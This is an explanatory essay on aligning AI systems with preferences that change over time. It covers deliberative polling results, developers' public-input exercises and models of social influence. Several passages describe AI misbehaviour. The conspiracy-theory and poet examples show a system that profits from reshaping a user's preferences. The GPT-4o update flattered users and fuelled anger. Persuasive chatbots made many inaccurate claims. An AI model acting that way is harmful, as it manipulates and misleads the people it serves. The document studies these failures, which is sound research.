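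Asking people again later lets them take consequences into account. According to *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, immediate judgments tend to rely on obvious qualities such as fluency, while later ones can include outcomes and what else the person could have done with the time. *RLHS* (2025) applies this idea to RLHF. People who rate an answer immediately are rating the outcome they expect, and the answer may have distorted that expectation. The method therefore simulates the consequences and shows them to people before they rate the answer. The paper argues theoretically that such hindsight generally reduces misalignment, but the quality of simulated hindsight depends on the quality of the simulation.

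A later rating also covers only what happened. Someone who received the referral cannot report from experience how the detailed answer would have worked out. The developer also has to decide how long to wait before asking. The saver in the encyclopedia's example might be content with his spending after a week and regret it after 20 years. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how dissatisfied people may be when they look back from a chosen date. It notes that a developer could instead use a longer window or give less weight to later regret, and that these choices are value judgments.

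### Waiting periods

A waiting period between a decision and its effect can remove the advantage of an immediate benefit. If Constantine and Patience always decide a day ahead, they compare 13 with 13.35 and choose the 15. The AI tutor's developer could choose each week's lessons a week earlier while still giving everyone equal weight, and the guided exercise would win every time. This works only if the people deciding can't change their choice during the waiting period, because otherwise they could again compare an immediate benefit with a later one.

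Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that their model can also describe enforced breaks on a platform. Suppose p, the chance of continuing on impulse, is 0.8, and half of all items end with a pause long enough for the reflective self to take over. That chance then falls to 0.4, and the net benefit rises from 1 to 4.3, assuming the pause itself does not reduce it. The average visit shortens from 14 items to 10.7, so a platform that judged the change by length of visit would reject it.

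A waiting period for the hourly panel would work like the switching rules that require a majority to last. Like those rules, it would delay the response to a real danger, so it is better suited to choices that can safely wait, such as the assistant's usual tone.

### Binding rules

Jackson and Yariv conclude that groups whose members discount the future at different rates must either use commitment devices or accept reversals. A binding rule is the strongest such device. For example, the panel could decide on a quiet morning that the assistant will give A for the next month, whatever people choose after a news story.

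The obvious objection is that this lets an earlier self rule a later one. The earlier self may have underestimated how upset she would be or failed to foresee a new fact, and she does not have to live through the moment. In a group, the earlier majority also rules other people. A 55% majority in January could bind an 80% majority in February, including people who did not use the assistant in January and so had no vote.

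However, refusing to bind anyone favors the latest self, who can always undo the plans of earlier ones, so someone who plans to save may never do so. The case for commitment is strongest when the same people make the plan and live with it, when they have regretted the same lapse before, and when breaking the plan does lasting harm. It is weak when they face a situation for the first time.

Weaker commitments can meet some of the objection. A rule can expire after a month, or allow people to cancel it if they confirm the decision a day later. It can also include exceptions for new facts, such as evidence that a detailed answer has caused harm. If the assistant does not have to treat everyone alike, users can set such rules only for themselves. A student could tell the tutor not to give her worked solutions before a deadline. The rule would still bind her if she later had a good reason to want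 a solution that night.

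## What people think after deliberation, and whether it lasts

A binding rule is easier to defend if the people who choose it have thought about it. A member of the hourly panel who answers on a quiet morning may be calm but still know little about the question and spend only ten seconds on it. Deliberative polling is a way to find out what a cross-section of the public would think with balanced information and time to discuss it. Researchers call the resulting views considered judgments. If considered judgments hold steady while everyday opinion changes, a developer could use them to set rules that outlast a news story.

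### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe these steps:

1. A polling organization recruits a random sample of the public and surveys them before they see any material.
2. An advisory committee whose members disagree with each other checks a briefing that gives the arguments for and against each proposal.
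3. The participants meet, usually for a weekend, in randomly assigned groups of about a dozen. A moderator covers the arguments on each side without revealing a personal opinion.
4. Each group agrees on questions, and experts with opposing views answer them in front of everyone.
5. The participants answer the original survey again, in private. They never vote as a group or try to reach a consensus.
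6. Where possible, a control group answers both surveys at about the same times, without the briefing or the discussions.

The control group shows how much opinion would have changed anyway. If a big news story broke during the weekend, it would reach both groups, so only the difference between them would count as an effect of deliberation.

### America in One Room

The best-known recent example is America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas in September 2019. All but three stayed to the end. Another 844 voters formed the control group. Both groups rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor).

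Fishkin, Siu and colleagues concentrated on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most. On each of these, most Democrats who took a side opposed most Republicans who did, and at least 15% of each party chose the most extreme answer. Some of the changes were very large:

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
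| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

The parties' average ratings moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, though not always because both sides became more moderate. Democrats' support for the trade agreement also rose, from 66% to 88%, and on refugees they moved further from the middle while Republicans moved toward the Democrats' position.

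Participants also felt more warmly toward the other party. On a 100-point scale, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings hardly changed.

### What was left a year later

For Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, the researchers surveyed both groups again in July 2020, in the weeks before that year's presidential election and after it. They averaged each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a policy score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' average scores were:

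| Issue | Before | Right after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Overall | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Two-thirds of the overall shift had disappeared after ten months. On immigration, where opinion had moved most, about 70% of the shift had gone. Only health care kept nearly all of its change, which was small to begin with.

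The remaining 0.09 points were statistically significant when the researchers compared participants with their own earlier answers, but the paper says the long-term effects "appear to wash out" when participants are compared with the control group. CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a summary from a Stanford research center, says the difference from the control group was still significant. The paper is the better authority, and a change of 0.09 on this scale would matter little either way. In PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), the project's researchers say that participants had mostly returned to their old policy views and feelings about the other party.

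The increase in political engagement lasted better. In the follow-up surveys, participants were more likely than the control group to follow the campaign closely and to think their own political opinions were worth listening to. They were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. They had not known this any better at the end of the weekend, so they must have learned it afterward.

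In the autumn of 2020, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a gap of 28 points. In the control group, the gap was four points, at 44.6% to 40.8%.

Deliberation probably caused only part of this difference. Before the weekend, the participants' policy scores were already 0.33 points more liberal than the control group's, a larger gap than the 0.27 points they moved in Dallas. The share of Republicans was also five points higher in the control group. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues show that these differences stayed about the same from survey to survey, so people dropping out did not create them, but differences that existed from the start can still affect the vote.

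To allow for this, the researchers used the control group to build a model that predicts people's votes from their initial characteristics, including their party and their opinions of Biden and Trump. The model was accurate for most participants but underestimated support for Biden among those with policy scores between 3 and 5. Another analysis estimated that the weekend's policy shifts raised the probability of voting for Biden by about two percentage points for participants overall and six for this middle group. Biden's share was 15 points higher among participants than in the control group, so the policy shifts account for little of the difference. Deliberation may also have affected votes in other ways, but there is stronger evidence that its effect lasted than that it was large.

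### A second poll with a different pattern

In 2021 the same researchers held a national deliberative poll on climate and energy. This time 962 people met online in 104 small groups, and about 670 others formed the control group. The researchers surveyed both groups again about a year later. The table gives average policy scores for people who answered all three surveys, where 0 is the most favorable to climate action:

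| Group | Before | Right after | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3.74 | 3.30 | 3.75 |
| Control group | 3.97 | 3.98 | 4.29 |

About two-thirds of the deliberation's effect lasted a year, assuming the participants would otherwise have changed in the same way as the control group. The gap between the groups grew by 0.45 points during the deliberation, and a year later it was still 0.31 points wider than at the start. By then the participants' views were almost exactly where they had started, while the control group had become less favorable to climate action.

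Comparing participants with the control group reveals a remaining effect on policy views in the climate poll, but the same comparison made the remaining effect disappear in the earlier poll. The effect may have lasted longer in the climate poll because people spent all their time on one subject instead of five, though two polls are too few to tell.

### Whether another group would reach the same conclusion

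For a developer, whether a different sample would reach the same conclusion matters more than whether participants keep their new opinions. People can forget an argument within months and still find it convincing when they hear it again.

Some evidence comes from deliberative polls that Texas electric companies commissioned in the 1990s. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) report how participants ranked ways to meet electricity demand. Five companies offered essentially the same four options to separate samples of between 175 and 232 people. Before deliberation, renewable energy beat every other option head to head in four of the five samples, and energy conservation did so in the fifth. Afterward, conservation won in four and renewable energy in one.

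Considered judgments in one region therefore predicted those in another well, but not perfectly. These judgments also differed from first impressions in a consistent direction. But the polls were held in different parts of the state, so they do not show how the same population would judge the question a year later.

### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Deliberation might also make people's preferences easier to combine. Voting cycles like the one among the hourly panel's three options are impossible if everyone's preferences are single-peaked. This means the options can be put in one order, shared by everyone, in which each person has a favorite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction.

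The panel's options have a natural order by detail, from A (the detailed answer) through C (a brief answer and a referral) to B (the referral alone). A person's preferences are single-peaked on this scale unless she ranks C, the middle option, last. Ranking them A, then C, then B is therefore single-peaked, while A, then B, then C is not.

In the first hour of the cycle, 34% of the panel ranked the options A, B, C, another 33% ranked them B, C, A, and 33% ranked them C, A, B. Suppose that, after a discussion, everyone in the first group decides that a brief answer is better than none and changes their ranking to A, C, B. Nobody's favorite has changed, so the panel is as divided as before. But 66% now prefer C to A and 67% prefer C to B, so C wins. With the same change in the next two hours, C wins those too, whereas the original rankings produced a different winner each hour.

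The winner is the favorite of the person in the middle of the scale, so if a few people change their minds, the result stays the same unless the middle person's favorite changes.

Large groups seldom have perfectly single-peaked preferences, so List and colleagues measure how close they come:

proximity = largest number of people whose rankings fit one order / number of people.

With three options and no ties, the lowest possible proximity is two-thirds. The panel's original rankings have a proximity of 67%, almost the minimum, and the revised ones have 100%. In computer simulations, List and colleagues found that groups with higher proximity were more likely to have an option that beats every other option head to head.

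They then compared rankings before and after deliberation on 13 issues from nine deliberative polls. Proximity rose by 10 percentage points on average, but the increase depended on how much public attention the issue had already received:

| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average change in proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | +14 points |
| Moderate | 3 | +12 points |
| High | 3 | −1 point |

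Proximity rose most, from 52% to 80%, on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share tax revenue. It fell from 83% to 78% on whether Australia should become a republic, which was already a national debate.

Agreement on a first choice fell on nine of the 13 issues after people deliberated. List and colleagues suggest that discussion helps people see what the choice involves. For example, coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and natural gas is in between. People can agree on this order while disagreeing about how much to pay for cleaner power.

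Participants could instead have copied the rankings of politicians they trust. But on the ten issues with enough factual questions to check, proximity rose by 15 points among those who knew more at the end and by only five among the rest, which suggests that learning played a part. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues report an experiment within the New Haven poll in which half the participants discussed the airport first and half tax revenue first. On tax revenue, most or all of each half's increase in proximity came during the part of the weekend when that half discussed it, which also suggests that discussion had an effect.

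*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021) qualifies the theory with computer simulations. Rational deliberation tended to produce preferences with a flat top, where several neighboring options may tie as a person's favorite, and these preferences still prevent cycles. But when the simulated participants were strongly biased toward their own opinions, deliberation tended to create incoherent group preferences.

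The benefit is limited for the hourly panel. A choice between only A and B cannot produce a cycle, and a major news story would make the question a high-attention issue, the kind on which List and colleagues found no increase.

### Four objections

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion pushes groups toward extremes. If most members already lean one way, they hear more arguments for that side and may also adjust their views to fit in. Deliberative polls use balanced briefings, randomly mixed groups and private questionnaires to prevent this. *Deliberative Distortions?* tests whether they succeed, using 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue from 21 deliberative polls. It finds no strong or regular tendency for groups to become more extreme. Members' opinions became slightly more alike, and groups moved slightly toward the center. This is good evidence about deliberative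 polls, but it doesn't carry over to discussions without these safeguards.

The organizers might also steer the result through the briefing or the moderators. In Dallas, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group, but people may not notice subtle influence, and their answers are not evidence about the briefing. Two other facts are more reassuring. Participants moved left on immigration but right on the economy, so the event did not push them in a single political direction. Fishkin and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

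The organizers still decide which proposals and arguments to include. To test how much this matters, they could ask two independent committees to write briefings on the same question and give each briefing to half the sample. If the halves reached different conclusions, the result would depend on who wrote the briefing.

Confident or educated people may also dominate the discussion, while those who dislike conflict stay quiet. *Deliberative Distortions?* tests for this by checking whether groups move toward the initial views of their socially advantaged members, and finds no regular pattern. That result is about opinions rather than speaking time, and surveys before and after the discussion would not show whether a quiet member had a good argument that nobody heard.

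The final objection is that the samples are small and unusual. With 523 people, chance alone typically moves a percentage by about 2.2 points. But members of a group influence each other, so each additional answer adds less information. With a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 13, the 523 participants would count as about 238 independent people, and the typical error would be 3.2 points. Results for a single party are less precise, since only about 120 participants identified as Republicans. Chance is unlikely to explain a 31-point fall in support, but it could explain a change of a few points.

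If the people who agree to take part are unusual, a larger sample does not remove the resulting bias. For the climate poll, the polling organization invited 24,519 people to take the first survey; 7,980 answered it and 962 completed the whole process. Weighting can correct for differences in age, education or party, but probably not for a greater willingness to change one's mind. The control group does not solve this either, because its members only had to answer surveys.

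### Public input on how AI should behave

AI developers have run several exercises to find out what the public wants from their systems. Some of these collect opinions without any discussion.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans help write rules for a chatbot. The project, Collective Constitutional AI, used an online tool called Polis, in which people vote on short statements and add their own but do not talk to each other. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Researchers turned the widely supported statements into a set of principles and trained an experimental model on them. The model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and performed about as well on tests of language and math. Anthropic collected this input only once, and later added a principle from the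 project, about respect for disability rights, to the principles for its Claude 3 models.

Meta's community forums, which it runs with Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford, are closer to deliberative polls. In 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. Majorities in all four countries accepted that a chatbot could use past conversations to improve its answers, provided that users knew about it. In 2024, about 1,000 people from five other countries discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Because the forums involved different people and different questions, they do not show how opinion changed from one to the next. Meta said the results would inform its work on AI, but it does not appear to have publicly linked them to a specific change in a model.

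OpenAI's collective alignment project, published in August 2025, surveyed more than 1,000 people from 19 countries. Each person ranked several possible answers to sensitive prompts and explained the ranking, without discussing it with others. OpenAI collected the rankings once and compared them with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. People mostly agreed with it. Where they disagreed, OpenAI changed some passages of the Model Spec and postponed or rejected other changes.

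Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is a language model that writes a statement on behalf of a small group to help its members find common ground. Each member first writes an opinion. The system drafts many possible statements, predicts how each member would rank them and selects a winner with a voting rule. The members then criticize the winning statement, and the system revises it.

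In experiments with more than 5,700 people in Britain, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterward. Participants gave input twice on each question, both times in the same session. The experiments did not use the group statements to change how an AI system behaves.

Of these exercises, only Meta's forums and the Habermas Machine experiments can show how exchanging views affected people's opinions. No developer seems to have published a follow-up with the same people months later, so it is unclear whether the resulting rules reflect lasting judgments or the mood of a particular week.

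### Whether deliberation can keep up with the news

The climate poll took about seven weeks from the first survey in early August 2021 to the last in late September, not counting the time to write the briefing. The news story that affects the hourly panel fades in six hours, so an ordinary deliberative poll that began when the story broke would finish long after the assistant had switched to B and back.

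AI-assisted moderation makes discussions much faster to arrange. Fishkin and colleagues describe an online platform at Stanford that has handled up to 1,000 people in 104 groups and could in theory handle any number. The software manages a speaking queue, prompts quiet participants and asks the group whether it has covered the arguments for and against a proposal. Speakers get 45 seconds at a time, so in a 90-minute session ten people could each speak 12 times, for a total of nine minutes each.

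A developer could recruit 1,000 people in advance and pay them to be available at short notice. They might finish a session within three hours of a story breaking, while it still mattered, but they would lack a balanced briefing, because even experts may not know that early whether the assistant's answer caused the harm or whether the report is true. A rushed briefing would also give more influence to whoever wrote it. The participants could still discuss what to do under uncertainty.

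Before any story broke, the same people could deliberate much better about what the assistant should do if a report blamed a detailed answer for harm. They might decide that it should keep giving A until an independent investigator confirms the connection, then give C, the brief answer with a referral, until a review is complete. When a story broke, the assistant would follow this rule instead of the hourly majority. The panel could still alert the developer that something had happened, and the developer would check whether the rule's conditions were met.

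Such a rule needs regular review, because people's everyday views may drift away from it. Fishkin and colleagues argue that this drift does not undermine the original recommendation, since people made it when the arguments were fresh. This argument is reasonable if people have forgotten the arguments they heard, but weaker if they have had new experiences with the assistant or learned that the briefing was wrong.

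A developer could distinguish these cases by holding another deliberation after a year, with half the seats for earlier participants and half for new ones. If the earlier participants arrive with their old opinions but support the rule again after rehearing the arguments, they had probably forgotten those arguments. If both halves reject the rule after an updated briefing, the developer should change it.

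People deliberating in advance will also fail to foresee some stories. They can still decide what the assistant should do in those cases, for instance that it should give C for up to 24 hours while a smaller group of them meets online. This limits how long the assistant relies on a guess, although some users will need an answer before the group meets.

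## When the system changes the opinions it measures

The methods so far mostly assume that a developer can measure people's opinions without changing them. With a widely used AI assistant, this assumption can fail in three ways. If the developer publishes the running result, people may take it into account the next time they answer. The assistant's replies may alter what people know, expect and want. And once people know that the assistant follows the latest figures, anyone with a stake in its behavior has a reason to try to shift those figures at the right moment.

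### Showing people the running result

Website ratings provide good evidence that a published result affects later answers. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports a randomized experiment on a social news site where users vote comments up or down. A comment with a high score may attract more positive votes because it is good, so the researchers randomly raised the initial ratings of some comments and lowered those of others. Raising the rating made further positive ratings 32% more likely and increased final scores by 25% on average.

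Lowering the rating had no such lasting effect. In a summary on his website, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) explains that some people followed the negative rating while others corrected it, and the two responses canceled out in the long run. The hourly panel chooses between two answers instead of voting one comment up or down, so the experiment does not show whether people would follow or correct a falsely low figure for the detailed answer (A).

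The altered scores might have attracted different voters, a composition effect. The researchers could check this because they could follow the same users over time and see when they abstained. Both kinds of manipulation led to more voting, but Taylor reports little evidence that they attracted different types of people. Within groups of similar users, the proportion of positive votes changed, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

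A displayed average can also make people's answers more alike without making the group more accurate. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, estimated facts such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. They answered each question five times, and between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing, depending on the question. They earned money for being close to the truth but not for agreeing with each other.

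The analysis uses an identity that holds for any set of estimates, with errors measured as squared distances:

error of the group's average = average individual error − diversity of the estimates.

When students saw other people's estimates, diversity fell sharply but the error of the average barely changed. By the identity, individual students must have become more accurate on average. They also became more confident. Anyone relying on the group would have been worse off, because the estimates clustered so closely that the truth was often near the edge of their range or outside it.

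The type of average the students saw also mattered. The true number of murders was 198, and the geometric mean of the first estimates, which extreme guesses affect less, was 174. A few huge guesses raised the ordinary mean to 838. Lorenz and colleagues displayed the ordinary mean, which pulled estimates upward. This happened to bring them closer to the truth, since most students had guessed too low.

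Other researchers dispute that social influence generally harms accuracy. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cites earlier work in which showing people statistics or arguments from a previous round improved their estimates. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduces the Zurich results with a mathematical model and argues that influence can help or harm, depending on how diverse and accurate the group is to begin with.

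This dispute matters less for the panel, because there is no correct share of people who should prefer A. The loss of independence is more relevant because it makes each answer less informative, as it would among annotators who influence each other. Lorenz and colleagues expected herding to be even stronger on questions of opinion but did not test this.

### Whether a false reading wears off

Two standard models of social influence give different predictions about how long a false figure would affect the panel. In the model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each person's new opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions:

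x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t).

Here x_j(t) is person j's opinion at time t, and w_ij is the weight person i gives it. Each person's weights add up to 1. For the panel, x can be a person's probability of choosing A. Suppose everyone gives a weight of 0.8 to their own current view and 0.2 to the displayed figure, which is normally the group's average.

One hour the panel displays 41% by mistake, although 55% still prefer A. True support becomes

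0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 41 = 52.2%.

The next hour's figure is accurate, so people see 52.2%. This matches the group's new average, so support stays there instead of returning to 55%. A second false reading of 41% would reduce support to just under 50%, giving the referral (B) a real majority.

The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen added a pull toward each person's original opinion:

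x_i(t+1) = s_i Σ_j w_ij x_j(t) + (1 − s_i) x_i(0).

The number s_i is the person's susceptibility to influence. If it is 0.9, the original view always keeps a weight of 0.1. Suppose the current view gets 0.7 and the displayed figure gets 0.2. One false reading again lowers support to 52.2%, but the gap then shrinks by 10% every hour and halves in about six and a half hours.

| True support for A | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen |
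|---|---|---|
| Before the false reading | 55% | 55% |
| After one false reading | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| A day later | 52.2% | 54.8% |
| After six false readings in a row | 44.7% | 46.8% |
| A day after those six | 44.7% | 54.3% |

In the DeGroot model, even honestly reported figures would shift opinion. Each hour's figure typically has a chance error of about 1.6 points, and people would absorb a fifth of it. These shifts accumulate, so after a week support would typically be about four points from where it started, and there would be about a one in nine chance that B had a majority. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, support would typically stay within about 0.7 points of its starting level.

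The experiments do not show which model fits people better. The comment scores on the news site stayed higher, but each score combined votes from many users, so it doesn't show how long any one person was affected. The Zurich students kept seeing each other's estimates for the rest of the experiment. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* says earlier studies of popularity suggested that the arbitrary choices of early deciders can stay dominant among people who decide later. A developer could test which model fits the panel by showing a random half of the members a past figure once, then asking both halves for their preferences over the following week.

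Asking people for an opinion can also change it, even if nobody sees the result. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that after making a choice, people often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially if their initial preference was weak. Someone who picks A one morning without much thought may therefore be more attached to it by the afternoon. Anyone who repeatedly polls the same people could mistake this for a settled view gradually emerging.

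### When the assistant's answers change what people want

An assistant's answers can influence people even if it displays no figures. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by extending the Markov decision process, the description of repeated choices that Parkes and Procaccia used for groups. In an ordinary version for AI, the reward for an action depends on the state of the world, but here it also depends on the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates things.

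Each action can change both the world and θ. If s is the state of the world and a is the action, the model specifies

the probability of moving from (s, θ) to (s′, θ′) after action a,

and a reward R_θ(s, a, s′) for each possible θ. The same action can thus be good according to a person's present preferences and bad according to the ones it produces.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob does not want to see them and values the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further one at 100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, three conspiracy theories give −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is better than doing nothing. Over three or more steps, the best policy by this measure is to convert him.

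The model cannot say whether this is wrong. With a different story attached to the same numbers, such as a student who dislikes a subject until a tutor gets her interested, the influence might seem desirable. A developer has to choose which of the person's preferences should judge the outcome. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing:

| Objective | How it judges the AI's actions | Main problem |
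|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each moment | It can pay to change preferences that are hard to satisfy |
| Final reward | By the preferences at the end | The AI can do anything that the person ends up approving of |
| Initial reward | By the preferences at the start | It can lock in views that the person would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences the person would have developed without the AI | It gives up on helping the person improve on them |
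| Constrained real-time reward | By current preferences, but the AI may not alter how they develop | It may rule out nearly all useful actions |
| Myopic reward | By the immediate reaction only | It ignores later harm, and some influence works at once |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the developer considers correct | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences that could arise, each compared with inaction | Often only inaction passes |

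A system that judges outcomes by people's initial preferences can still have a reason to influence them. In another example, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI system that maximizes reward by his original preferences will push him to become a poet and keep him one, even though he is miserable. Myopic systems have a different weakness. A system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, which gets a good immediate response but loses users' trust later.

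Carroll and colleagues suggest that the model could also describe the changing preferences of a group. Suppose people get used to whatever the assistant does. Support for B starts at 45% and rises by five points each hour the assistant gives B, up to a maximum of 80%. It stays the same when the assistant gives A. The system's score for each hour is the percentage of people who get the answer they prefer at that time.

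Giving A scores 55 every hour. Giving B scores 45, 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 in the first six hours. The totals are equal after five hours, and after six B leads by 345 to 330. A system that plans four hours ahead will give A, and one that plans six hours ahead will give B, creating the majority that it then satisfies. If the developer judges the whole period by people's preferences at the end, B wins even when the period is only three hours, but if the developer uses people's original preferences, A wins however long the period is.

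This is an instance of a theorem in the paper about a class of simple cases where preferences can change once, irreversibly. If people would give higher scores on average after the change than the system could ever obtain before it, real-time reward favors making the change once the system plans far enough ahead. Shortening the planning period removes this incentive but also hides slow harms, such as those from clickbait.

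### Why the cautious criterion favors inaction

The UD in ParetoUD stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy passes this test if every set of preferences that could arise rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

expected total reward of the policy, judged by θ ≥ expected total reward of inaction, judged by θ, for every θ.

Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one that no other passing policy improves on under some preferences without doing worse under others. A policy therefore fails if it is worse than inaction under any possible θ. Any plan that shows Bob a conspiracy theory is worse than inaction by his original preferences, so it fails even if the converted Bob would be delighted, and only inaction is left.

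Adding more possible preferences can only add vetoes, even if nobody holds those preferences now and they would arise only if the AI behaved badly. This criterion therefore allows an assistant to do less when it has more ability to change people.

To apply the criterion to the panel, the developer has to decide what counts as inaction, since an assistant has to say something. If giving A is the baseline, the criterion rules out a switch to B because people's original preferences rate B lower. But if the assistant has been giving B, the criterion rules out a switch to A because people who are used to B prefer it. Either way, the assistant keeps giving the answer it already gives. C, the brief answer with a referral, could replace that answer only if no possible set of preferences rated C lower than it.

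Carroll and colleagues treat this as a dilemma and do not recommend the cautious criterion for general use. A developer can either act only where all possible preferences agree, which will often mean doing nothing, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. Their deliberately simple examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. The examples also assume that the developer knows how people's preferences change, so real cases would be harder.

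### Flattery in GPT-4o

Carroll and colleagues compare RLHF to judging by final preferences, because annotators rate an answer after reading it. Training can then reward anything that wins the annotator over, including flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving out awkward information. The effects of such a reward can reach the public, as they did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

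According to OpenAI, the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Besides the new signal from users' ratings, the update included fresher data and better use of the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers.

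OpenAI's usual checks before a release included small trials comparing the new version with the old one, and users seemed to like the new one. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Two days after the rollout ended, it made its first attempt to reduce the flattery by changing the model's standing instructions.

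The ratings were one of several causes, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separates their effects. The incident is evidence that training on short-term approval can reward flattery. It does not show whether the flattery changed what users believed or wanted, because nobody appears to have compared their opinions before and after.

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This would help with flattery that people enjoy at first and later resent. It would not help if the assistant had changed people enough that they stayed satisfied, as in Bob's case, and a longer planning period can strengthen the incentive to change them. OpenAI also committed to blocking a release over problems with the model's behavior even when user trials look good. That commitment avoids this weakness because it doesn't depend on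 users' approval.

### How far conversations with AI shift opinion

Experiments since 2025 have measured how much AI models can change people's views when researchers instruct the models to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and, across the conditions, raised agreement with the model's position by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions raised agreement by an estimated 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at first.

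One month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. If the effect faded at a constant rate, its half-life was about three weeks, compared with one to four days for the political advertisements that Hill and colleagues studied. But the effect was measured only twice, so it is unclear whether the rate was constant. Part of the effect may have disappeared within days while the rest lasted.

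Effects were smaller in a presidential race, where most people had already made up their minds. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarizes experiments by Lin and colleagues with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election. A conversation moved support toward the chatbot's candidate by two to three points out of 100, and about a third of this shift remained after a month. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that a pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters almost four points toward Trump, and a pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump voters about 2.3 points toward Harris. On a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, the shifts exceeded ten points. Few people will have firm views on the hourly panel's question, so it is probably more like the ballot measure than the election.

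The models in the 2025 British experiments persuaded people mainly by supplying many factual claims. In the most persuasive conditions, 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Ordinary development can unintentionally make a model both more persuasive and less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which probably differed only in the training OpenAI gave them after the initial phase. The later version was 3.5 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

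Studies disagree about whether AI is more persuasive in conversation. In the 2025 British experiments, talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive or personally tailored messages over a generic one, but the British experiments were much larger and so better able to detect a difference of about three points. Perceived bias also affects persuasion. According to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased.

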